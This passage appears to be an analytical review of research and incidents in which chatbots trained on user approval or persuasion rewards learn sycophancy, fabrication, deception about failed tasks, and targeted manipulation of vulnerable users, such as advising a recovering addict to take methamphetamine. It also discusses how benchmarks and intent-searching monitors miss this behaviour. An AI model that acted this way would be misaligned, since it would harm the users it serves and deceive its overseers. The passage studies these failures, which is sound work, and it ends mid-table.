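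The team also used GPT-4o-mini, with different prompts, to measure most of the harm that remained after training. It could have missed the same kinds of harmful reply in both filtering and measurement, so the filtered models may have been somewhat more harmful than they looked. This is less of a concern in action-advice, where the team counted how often simulated users took the harmful action.

### Standard benchmarks missed the targeted harm

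Williams and colleagues then tested their trained models on two public benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language. The first sycophancy benchmark has 1,070 quiz questions and measures how much accuracy changes when the user suggests an answer. In the second, the model gives feedback on 210 arguments, poems and maths solutions, and the benchmark measures whether that feedback changes when the user claims to like or dislike the work. In the toxicity benchmark, the model completes each of 400 unfinished sentences 25 times, and the score counts the sentences with at least one toxic completion. Higher scores are worse on all three.

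| Model | Quiz answers | Feedback on work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking-assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Action-advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political-questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

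On these tests, the model that targeted 2% of users and the action-advice model, which had learned to talk people into harmful choices, both scored slightly better than the untrained model. Training with safety data produced the best scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy-talk, so a developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

The tests did detect a change in the models that flattered every user. When all therapy-talk users were gameable, the quiz and toxicity scores both rose by half, and training on political questions raised the quiz score even more. The claim that benchmarks miss learned manipulation is therefore strongest for targeted harm and for deception about a task.

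A quiz question contains neither a personal crisis nor a failed booking, so it lacks the cues for the behaviour the model learned. Adding an instruction to manipulate wouldn't supply those cues either. But a tester who guessed the right cue could have found the problem quickly. The researchers asked a model trained with 10% gameable users whether to try methamphetamine, and it strongly advised against it. When they added two character traits describing dependence on the chatbot, it recommended the drug. To find the problem in the model trained on favourite colours, a tester would have had to guess that the cue was red.

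### Reasons the model gave for harmful advice

The researchers also asked that model to reason in a private scratchpad before it answered. Training had not used a scratchpad, so the ratings had never directly rewarded any particular reasoning. The researchers compared the model's reasoning about pairs of users who differed only in character traits.

One pair involved a man named Pedro, who had been off methamphetamine for three days and feared losing his job because he was exhausted. When his traits suggested that he was independent, the model planned to remind him of the drug's dangers and look for other ways to manage his tiredness. When they suggested that he depended on the chatbot, it planned to leave out the negative consequences and reassure him, reasoning that the drug would help him feel worthy and keep working.

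The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning), after the human habit of elaborately justifying what one already wants to do. In an extreme test, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain that the drug would kill the user. The model usually concluded that the doctors were wrong. In one of 20 attempts, its reasoning led it to advise against the drug, the only time in the analysis that the scratchpad changed a harmful answer. Yet when the researchers asked about drug use in general terms, the model answered that recommending it was never excusable.

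In rare cases the notes were openly sinister and mentioned exploiting the user's vulnerabilities or keeping control over his life. These notes should be read with caution, because the scratchpad prompt told the model to keep asking why it had its goals until it reached the root of its motivation, and then to question that too. Williams and colleagues call this prompt very extreme and used it because milder versions produced vague answers. A model pushed this hard to find a deeper motive may invent one. In Pedro's case, the model also wrote that it wanted to keep him coming back to therapy, although therapy-talk conversations lasted one turn and no reward depended on his return.

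The researchers likewise warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. The notes therefore can't show whether it intended to manipulate anyone, but they are still relevant to detection. In *CogManip*, the prompt gave the model a hidden target, which a judge could look for in its strategy notes. A model trained on approval has no such target to write down. Its notes may describe a caring therapist, so a monitor that searches for admissions of bad intent would often find none.

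### How well simulated users stand in for real ones

The simulated ratings were the least realistic part of the experiment. Williams and colleagues reply that the ratings need to be realistic for only a small minority of users, since the 2% result suggests that a minority is enough for a model to learn harmful behaviour. They expect to find users who want validation, users who can't yet see the harm, and some who reward harmful behaviour on purpose. In support of the last possibility, *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to spread false information through a model's answers.

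This reply answers the objection that most people would never reward encouragement to take heroin, but it is less convincing about the quality of the signal. The reward was the probability-weighted average of the ratings the simulated user might have given, so it contained very little noise. Gameable users also wanted encouragement every time. Real people rarely click thumbs up or down, and they do so for many reasons, such as the response's length or their mood. A company would therefore need far more conversations to find the same pattern, though it would also have far more.

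The word "gameable" is also a problem. The therapy-talk notes describe users who are easily led, but according to a footnote in the paper, they are not gullible in how they rate. They give high ratings only when the chatbot approves of what they already want to do. Someone who was easily led might be just as pleased with good advice, delivered warmly, and their ratings would then not reward harmful answers over good ones. The therapy-talk results are mainly about people who want a harmful answer, who may or may not be the most suggestible.

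*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which also trains models on simulated audiences, cites studies in which language models simulated people accurately enough to match experimental results. This supports the general method, but accurate average predictions don't guarantee realistic behaviour from the unusual users on whom targeting depends. In the DeepMind study, simulated participants drew out more than twice as many manipulative cues as real ones. Williams and colleagues did not test real users because of cost and ethics, but they cite a study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects with human evaluators in lower-stakes tasks.

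The booking tool always failed and risky choices in action-advice always went well, which the researchers accept is unrealistic. A model that never sees a successful booking can learn to hide the result every time, without learning when a lie would earn better feedback. The researchers' stated aim was to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations. The settings are adequate for that, but they don't show how often it would happen in a real product.

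Model size is another limitation. The team repeated the training with three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights, and problematic behaviour rose significantly in all of them. The effect is therefore not specific to Llama, but all these models are small and old by the standards of 2026. A larger model would probably be better at working out what a particular user wants to hear, but its safety training might be harder to overwrite, so training could produce more or less problematic behaviour than it did in these models.

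The conversations were also very short. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than with one or two turns. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. The experiment covers immediate approval but not retention.

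## Training on the choices of simulated customers, voters and readers

Except in the booking task, Williams and colleagues' prompts had little to do with honesty, so their experiments are a weak test of whether an instruction can suppress behavior learned from a reward. In a better test, El and Zou trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users while instructing the models to stick to the facts.

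### Learning from the winning message

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write one-paragraph sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, short campaign speeches for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

For each training text, the model wrote two messages, reasoning privately before each. GPT-4o-mini then played an audience of 20 people, who gave their thoughts on both messages and chose one. They didn't see the source text, so they couldn't check the messages' claims against it.

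The simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, keeps the message that most of the audience preferred and discards the other. The model then learns to reproduce the winner and the reasoning that led to it. If a is the source text and w is the winning message with its reasoning, training minimizes the average of

−log P(w | a)

The other method, which El and Zou call text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each of the 20 audience members thought. With t₁ to t₂₀ as those thoughts and m₁ and m₂ as the two messages, it adds this term:

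−[log P(t₁ | a, m₁, m₂) + … + log P(t₂₀ | a, m₁, m₂)]

The reasoning behind it is that a choice reveals only which pitch won, while a comment may identify the phrase that won it.

Rejection fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the winner of each pair of messages, which is mild selection pressure. If one kind of falsehood appears in 1% of messages and wins every comparison, it will appear in about 2% of the winners. The trained models won 50.1% to 57.5% of comparisons with their untrained versions.

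### A 188.6% increase, from 17 posts to 49

GPT-4o judged the test messages for five kinds of harm. The table gives the percentage of messages with each kind and the relative changes El and Zou report.

| Harm | Model | Before | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in pitches | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 (+57.1%) | 1.27 (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 (+5.7%) | 2.60 (+14.0%) |
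| Disinformation in speeches | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 (+22.3%) | 7.23 (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 (+26.2%) | 6.41 (+26.2%) |
| Populism in speeches | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 (+12.5%) | 29.87 (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 (+6.2%) | 24.97 (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 (+139.2%) | 4.79 (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 (−14.7%) | 5.53 (−28.9%) |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 (+5.6%) | 1.86 (+16.3%) |
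| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 (+26.5%) | 1.37 (+39.8%) |

The largest relative increase was 188.6%, for disinformation in Qwen's posts, which rose from about 17 of 1,024 posts to 49. That increase is too large to be explained by chance variation in which posts the model wrote. The 14.0% rise in Llama's misrepresentation is much less impressive, from about 23 pitches to 27.

In their abstract, El and Zou pair each gain in performance with a rise in harm, but the two figures in some pairs come from different models or training methods. The 6.3% increase in sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback. In elections, the 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama and the 22.3% rise in disinformation comes from Qwen. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so a 6.3% gain means winning 56.3% of comparisons.

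Qwen's sales results don't fit the idea of a trade-off very well. Its misrepresentation rate rose proportionally more than the other model's, yet the trained model won at most 50.5% of comparisons with its untrained version. Either the extra misrepresentation didn't help it sell, or the increase is partly noise.

### The prompts asked for the truth

The sales prompt asked for a pitch that would encourage people to buy "while staying true to the provided description." The other prompts told the model to stay faithful to the candidate's biography or to the facts in the article. The misrepresentation measure and the two disinformation measures show whether the models followed these instructions. (Populism and unsafe encouragement need not involve a false claim.) With three measures and two models, there are six comparisons. The rate rose in five of them under both training methods, and only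 Llama's posts improved.

A tester with only the untrained models could run each prompt with and without its request for accuracy. If the request reduced false claims, it would be a safeguard for those models, but the test couldn't show whether it would still work after training. El and Zou didn't run the prompts without the request, so we don't know how much it reduced false claims even before training.

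Training on a reward can undo a request for accuracy. If the request halved the odds of a false claim, training that doubled them would cancel it out. The simulated audience couldn't see the source, so an invented detail lowered the model's reward only if it sounded implausible.

### How much of the increase is noise

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, whose profiles gave only age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. The untrained models' harm rates differed between the two experiments, though they should have been about the same because the writing prompts don't describe the audience. Untrained Qwen's disinformation rate in posts was 1.66% in the first experiment and 2.70% in the second, and untrained Llama's was 7.78% and then 5.86%.

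These differences strongly affect the relative figures. With text feedback, Qwen ended at 4.79% with both audiences, but because its starting rates differed, this was an increase of 188.6% in one experiment and 77.4% in the other. Llama's improvement of 2.25 points with the first audience is only slightly larger than the gap between its two starting rates.

Harm also rose less consistently with the second audience, in 13 of 20 comparisons against 18 of 20 with the first, although the models won over the second audience at least as well on average. Misrepresentation and populism rose every time, while disinformation in speeches didn't change on average. El and Zou accept that the effect depends on the audience and on the kind of harm. The consistent rise in misrepresentation is better evidence than any one of the small changes behind it, but its eight comparisons share four baselines. El and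 Zou also averaged three runs of the judge for each result, which doesn't show how much the rates would vary if they retrained the models.

The judge's questions are another weakness. For disinformation, GPT-4o looked for numbers or quantitative claims that weren't in the prompt. This catches one trained model's change of "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80, but it would also flag a correct figure that the model remembered, and miss a false claim with no number in it. For misrepresentation, it checked whether the pitch recommended, justified or minimized unfair or deceptive business practices, a question poorly suited to finding false product details. For example, one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description never mentioned the material.

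El and Zou checked the judge by hand on 20 messages for each kind of harm, ten positive and ten negative. For misrepresentation, the judge was right on eight of the positive examples and all of the negative ones. It did worst on unsafe encouragement, where it was right on only six of the positive examples. Because these harms are rare, ten negative examples are too few to test the judge adequately. If it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary pitches, the check would probably not reveal it, but those errors would outnumber the extra misrepresentation that El and Zou found.

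It is fair to object that the absolute changes behind the headline figures are small, but that doesn't show that this kind of training is safe. El and Zou trained each model for only one round on choices between two messages. A company could run many rounds, and their effects could compound.

### Real shoppers preferred the trained model's pitches

El and Zou tested one trained model on people recruited online. Participants saw 49 pairs of sales pitches, each with one pitch from the untrained model and one from the trained model, and chose the pitch that would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%. The simulated audience had preferred the trained model's pitch 55.9% of the time.

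The close match is encouraging, especially because the simulated customers included film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou treat the 925 choices as independent, but they came from 38 people judging the same 49 pairs, so the result is less certain than their p-value below 0.001 implies.

The test doesn't show that people reward false claims. The simulated gain matches that of Llama with text feedback, and GPT-4o found misrepresentation in only 2.6% of that model's pitches. At that rate, about one of the 49 pitches would have contained any, so people must have preferred them mostly for other reasons, perhaps because they were more specific or enthusiastic. False claims could still spread if they tend to accompany those qualities, as they accompanied long lists of facts in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Real customers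 may also know something about the product, which El and Zou suggest could lead them to penalize invented claims.

The experiment is also closer to optimizing an advertisement than to training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings. The models wrote a single message for everybody and learned from a majority vote, so a persuasive message that only one or two of the 20 liked would lose the vote. The models therefore couldn't learn, as the therapy chatbot did, to target individual users.

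### An explicit ban on fabrication

A later experiment used short exchanges instead of single messages and tested how well models follow a stricter instruction after training. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in cases tried at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three rounds to persuade a simulated juror. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for increasing the juror's estimate of the probability of guilt.

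The basic prompt included the line "Be honest about what you present." With a juror who started out sceptical, the models made up about one claim per trial before training and more than six after 100 training steps. One trained model cited surveillance video from a pub. Fabrication also increased when the trained models sold houses or gave nutrition advice, neither of which had been part of their training.

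Wei and colleagues then tried a much stricter prompt, which defined 11 forbidden techniques, such as inventing evidence or dictating what the juror should believe. Before training, it reduced the number of forbidden techniques per trial by 6.2% in the 4-billion-weight model and 13.8% in the 8-billion-weight one. Someone who tested only the prompted models, without training them, would have concluded that the prompt was a modest safeguard. But the effect faded as training went on, and the models used forbidden techniques even when their written reasoning referred to the rules.

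Changing the reward worked better. Subtracting 0.3 points for each forbidden technique reduced their number per trial by more than half over 200 training steps, but the models gained less in persuasiveness. The same language model applied the penalties and measured the result, so the prosecutors may partly have learned which techniques it overlooked. Human annotators agreed with 95% of its judgments in 30 trials, including some with models trained with the penalty, but they were reviewing its judgments rather than making their own from scratch.

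The increase in fabrication was probably so large partly because the juror's instructions stated that any evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true." Since the juror had to believe invented evidence, inventing it was a very effective way to earn reward. Real people would doubt some of it, and a real trial has a defence. The result is good evidence that a ban can fail when the reward favours breaking it, but it doesn't reliably show how often people would reward fabrication.

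Wei and colleagues also used prompts in a way that helps predict the effects of training. They had the models argue 100 test cases under the basic prompt, the ban, and 42 prompts that each allowed only one technique, then measured which techniques were associated with a higher final belief in guilt. Misrepresentation, dictating the juror's belief and false information had some of the strongest associations, and they were also the three techniques that reinforcement learning increased most. As in the work of Shapira and colleagues, the prompts supplied the examples, and the reward indicated which ones were likely to spread. But some legitimate techniques, such as logical appeals, also scored well, so this method could have narrowed down the candidates but not predicted which of them training would increase.

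Other evidence on training is mixed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that training models on the responses preferred by biased users consistently made them less honest. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no significant increase in deception after fine-tuning that favoured the company's interests, but it covered only a few open models and a modest number of conversations, so it could have missed a small effect. It also found that fine-tuning on examples graded for deception made lies more successful without clearly making them more frequent. The harm rates in El and Zou's experiment would not show this kind of change, because they measure how often harmful behaviour occurs, not how effective it is.

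## Evidence from deployed chatbots

Chatbot companies can train on the reactions of millions of real users, but they rarely publish the results. Meta has published one controlled trial. OpenAI explained a failed ChatGPT update after users complained, and reporters have since added details from OpenAI staff. In March 2026, users also noticed clickbait endings in ChatGPT's replies, which some people blamed on training and one researcher blamed on a system prompt.

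### Why Meta trained on hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, turned these hearts into a reward. They wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check the link, they compared users' reactions on their first day with retention, defined as being active between days 8 and 14. When a user's share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs down they were 7% lower. If 20% of new users normally came back, 8% higher odds would raise that to 21.3%.

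The comparison controlled for first-day chatbot use, but it still shows only a correlation. Someone who already likes the chatbot will probably both leave hearts and return, so collecting more hearts might not bring anyone back. Any effect would also be tiny. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, and the best model in Meta's live test raised that by 0.028 percentage points. If the 8% figure applies to hearts per message, the odds of retention would rise by about 0.02%. Han and colleagues report no retention results from the live test. Their experiment therefore measures approval, and retention was only part of the reason for choosing hearts.

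A reward model was trained on a million replies, a tenth of which users had marked with a heart, to predict the chance of a heart from the reply and up to ten turns of conversation. Replies without a heart counted as negative examples. Most people presumably never leave a heart, however pleased they are, so the reward model learned the tastes of those who do.

It predicted those tastes well. The team used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts, and the average scores had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. Meta had not trained any of the ten directly on hearts or instructed them to seek approval, so the scores predicted approval of ordinary replies.

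### The live test

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B that differed only in how much hearts counted. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

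| Measure | Hearts weight 0 | Hearts weight 0.1 | Hearts weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The reward for hearts very likely caused the differences in users' reactions, because the rest of the training was identical. Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million prompts to about 1,097 and 1,280. The smaller gain, about 9.7%, is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. The interval should probably be wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

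The reward model's predictions were consistent with the live test even for the models trained to score well on it. Its average score rose by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than hearts did, but both figures are within the live test's margins of error.

Helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose. Han and colleagues report losses of 4% and 16%, but a reward model's score has no natural zero, so the ranking of the three models is more informative than the percentages. Safety violations rose by about 1.4 percentage points, and tripling the weight on hearts did not raise them further. The paper gives no margin of error for that increase.

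People seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when the chatbot was right to refuse, so the hearts model gave lower scores to some safe replies. The team tried filtering such examples out of the model's training data, saw little improvement, and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

### Goodbyes instead of follow-up questions

Training on hearts made the replies more cheerful and added exclamation marks, but barely changed their length. At the highest weight, the model also began ending conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. The paper's introduction gives "Bye! Sending Love!" as an example. Han and colleagues report no visible problem like this at the lower weight, but in one of their samples, that model answers a greeting by saying how nice it was to chat.

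People often leave a heart as a closing gesture, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Goodbyes tend to occur when satisfied people react, and training picked up this association even though saying goodbye presumably doesn't make anyone happier.

Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline model. An instruction to maximize engagement would suggest asking more of them. The Grok persona's prompt, for instance, included an instruction to ask follow-up questions to keep the human engaged. A tester who told Llama to keep users talking would therefore probably have got the direction of this change wrong.

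An instruction closer to the reward, such as "make the user want to leave a heart", might have predicted the cheerful tone, but it seems less likely to have predicted the goodbyes, because few texts connect being loved with leaving early. The paper reports no test of either instruction. Scoring the baseline model's own replies with the hearts model would probably have worked better, since 0.72% of those replies already contained "bye".

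The goodbyes account for little of the gain in hearts. Even if adding "bye" to a message doubled its chance of a heart, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%, and Meta observed a 28% increase. Other kinds of farewell may have contributed, but the warmer tone probably contributed more. The team could spot the goodbyes because they were so odd. A harmful reply that read as warm would have been much easier to miss, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that a sentiment classifier and manual reading can't cover the finer changes in behaviour.

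### Who gave the extra hearts

Han and colleagues also split the live results by what people used the chatbot for. Among the ten most common uses, hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Lonely or dependent users are probably more common in these conversations than in requests for a recipe. But results split by use can't show whether a few people gave most of the extra hearts or whether the chatbot treated some people differently from others.

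The study did not measure manipulation or effects on vulnerable users. Its safety reward came from adversarial requests with harmful intent, and such a test can easily miss a chatbot that approves an ordinary person's bad decision. The hearts model was also poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones.

The sampled replies adapt to the user, but in harmless ways. One high-scoring reply used street slang to urge somebody to rise above "the thug life". When a user was having a bad day, the baseline model asked what was wrong, while the model trained on hearts offered a list of resources. The list might help a person in crisis but disappoint someone who wanted to talk, and you couldn't tell which had happened from a higher average number of hearts.

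The trial was also too small for the total number of hearts to show whether the chatbot targeted a small minority of users. If 2% of users were gameable, as in one of the experiments with simulated thumbs-up ratings, they would send about 20,000 of a million prompts and leave about 20 hearts at the average rate. If the chatbot doubled that to 40 by telling them what they wanted to hear, total hearts would rise by 2%, well within the margin of error. Meta's results therefore neither confirm nor contradict the finding that a model can learn to target 2% of users.

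### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users quickly began mocking its flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes one user who asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Such replies go beyond empty praise because they can exploit a person's state of mind.

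The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment is that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says user feedback likely contributed.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times*, give a firmer account. They report that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, put it more mildly, saying that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

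OpenAI has good access to the evidence and little reason to blame its own training falsely, but its posts describe no comparison model trained without the thumbs signal. The signal, added in April, also can't explain all the flattery, because the late-March version that OpenAI went back to was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had complained were sycophantic.

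User feedback could still have contributed to the earlier version. OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes teaching models with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of its usual method. The *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters link the flattery to a broader shift towards such data (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). On a page of notes with the same title, ziyunli quotes a passage in which people involved in the training also describe using ChatGPT users' choices between two replies. Engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. This last detail is second-hand and rests on unnamed sources.

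### What OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI's offline tests of the update's behaviour mostly looked good, and people in the trial liked it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, a gap similar to the one in Meta's trial. The main warning came from expert testers, some of whom thought the model "felt" slightly off.

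This episode therefore isn't an example of a prompted test giving false reassurance. A simple sycophancy benchmark with no special instruction might have detected the problem, as one did for the simulated models that flattered every user. Instructing a model to please the user would probably also have shown the kind of problem to expect.

The public easily spotted the general flattery, and OpenAI had begun to act within three days, but harm to a small minority is harder to see. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Not all of these cases are from the April update, and they don't establish that the chatbot caused the crises.

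OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users in a sample of conversations from after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August. At that rate, a trial with 100,000 people would include about 70 such users, too few to have much effect on an average rating. Nothing published shows that GPT-4o learned to single out these users. It may have agreed with their delusions because it tended to agree with everyone.

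### Retention decided which version OpenAI released

OpenAI had made many versions of the update, narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tested those on some of its users. Staff called the most successful one HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that it was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going.

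Retention was one of the criteria for choosing between finished models here, whether or not it was also a reward during training. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models instead of replies. If the versions differ in how much they flatter people, and flattery brings people back, the version with the best retention will tend to be a flattering one. A company that never trains on retention could therefore still end up with a model selected for it.

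In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. HH's results suggest that this will help only if the company chooses the right measure, because HH did well on daily return visits as well as immediate preferences, and people can return every day to something that is bad for them. OpenAI told the reporters that it tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

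Rewarding individual replies for retention is harder, because whether a user returns next week depends on many replies and on factors other than the chatbot. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals are hard to model, although they want to try retention next. Chai, a companion app, took an indirect approach in 2023. It trained a reward model on signs that users would keep talking, used the model to choose between candidate replies, and reported longer conversations and better retention.

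OpenAI's HH was too eager to continue conversations, while Meta's models ended them early. The two companies started from different models and used different mixtures of rewards, so the feedback signals may not explain the contrast. Still, the contrast fits what each company favoured, since Meta rewarded a gesture that people often make when leaving a conversation and OpenAI chose a version that brought people back. To write an instruction that imitates training on user feedback, a tester first has to know which feedback the company uses.

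### A suspected prompt and a temporary fix

Late on Sunday 27 April, the night before the rollback began, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. He seemed to blame the prompt, and outsiders could soon compare leaked copies of both versions.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) published the differences between the two prompts. The earlier prompt included an instruction for GPT-4o to "match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison later added that OpenAI had confirmed the line about the user's vibe wasn't the cause of the flattery, and that other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer. If so, the line can't by itself explain why the flattery got worse.

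OpenAI reports that the new prompt was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly while the company restored the earlier model, but its post gives no figures for how well the prompt worked. If the prompt did reduce the flattery, it partly hid a behaviour that came at least in part from training, and anyone testing the model that Sunday night would have underestimated what it had learned. It would also follow that fixing a behaviour with a prompt does not show that a prompt caused it.

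### OpenAI's use of user signals after GPT-4o

OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep using user feedback. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at 100,000 people.

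In a December 2025 memo, Altman asked for "better use of user signals", which Schechner and colleagues understand to include one-click feedback. They report that relying on such data had significantly increased the number of daily users, and that one person who had worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. Altman reportedly thinks the company has mitigated the worst effects.

Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced that the new model "directly reflects user feedback". That could equally mean that ratings served as a reward or that staff read complaints about the old model and then wrote new training examples or guidelines. Only in the first case could the model learn by trial and error what earns approval. Altman's memo is good evidence that OpenAI wanted to use more signals from users, but neither the memo nor the announcement establishes what OpenAI rewarded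 in the models it released in 2026.

### Teaser endings in March 2026

Soon after GPT-5.3 Instant came out, users complained that ChatGPT ended its replies with teasers for information it could have given straight away. OpenAI promised in its release notes to reduce endings such as "you'll never believe" and "I can tell you three things that…", according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update to Curb ChatGPT's Teaser-Style Follow-Ups*. These endings fit the definition of engagement manipulation because they steer people towards a longer conversation. Some people suspected that reinforcement learning had produced them.

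*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a personal post by someone about to join the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that a change of system prompt caused the teasers in ChatGPT's replies. The author asked GPT-5 models "How can I rake my yard?" 450 times without a system prompt and got no teasers, although the question had often drawn them on the ChatGPT website. Eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also produced no teasers in 864 replies to questions from Alpaca Eval, a general test set.

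The post also relies on timing. The teasers seemed to start in several ChatGPT models at once and to stop in all of them together. The author could still produce them on 16 March but not on 17 March. A company can edit the prompt for several models at once, but it would normally have to retrain each model separately. If the teasers need a system prompt and the timing did coincide across models, a change of prompt is a natural explanation.

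None of the 450 replies about raking contained a teaser, so the true rate on that question is unlikely to be above about 0.7%. This is good evidence that these models did not produce teasers everywhere. The other 864 replies are weaker evidence than their total implies, because only 492 came from OpenAI's models and 126 from GPT-5.3-chat, whose name is closest to that of the model in the release notes. Finding no teasers in 126 replies is compatible with a rate of up to about 2.4%.

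The result also depends on what counts as a teaser. OpenAI's release notes group "if you want" endings with "you'll never believe" endings, but the post counts offers of extra work separately from engagement bait. GPT-5.4 mini made such offers in 71% of its replies and GPT-5.4 nano in 57%, compared with 6% to 19% for the other six models. None of the models had a system prompt, so the difference comes from the models themselves, though not necessarily from training on user feedback. A new prompt may have turned a trained habit of offering more into clickbait. The author acknowledges this possibility and notes that a hidden effect of reinforcement learning may have made the teasers easy to trigger.

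The timing evidence is weaker. The author estimated when the teasers began using posts on Twitter, and calls the estimate speculative. The teasers' quick disappearance is also weak evidence about whether they came from training or a prompt, because OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o's weights in about 24 hours, and a prompt can suppress a trained behaviour even faster. The release notes describe an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, which could have involved new weights or a new prompt.

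### What removing the prompt can show

A behaviour that disappears when the system prompt is removed may still have been learned in training, because the prompt can act as a cue as well as an instruction. One of the simulated therapy chatbots, for example, recommended methamphetamine only when notes described the user as dependent on the chatbot. A tester who deleted the notes would have seen the harmful advice disappear and might have concluded that the notes alone caused it, although the chatbot had learned the behaviour from ratings. If OpenAI trained its models with prompts like those on the ChatGPT website, teasers learned from a reward could also depend on such a prompt.

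A fuller test would run the models from before and after the change, each with both the old and new prompts. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of teasers across these combinations.

| Explanation | Old model, old prompt | Old model, new prompt | New model, old prompt | New model, new prompt |
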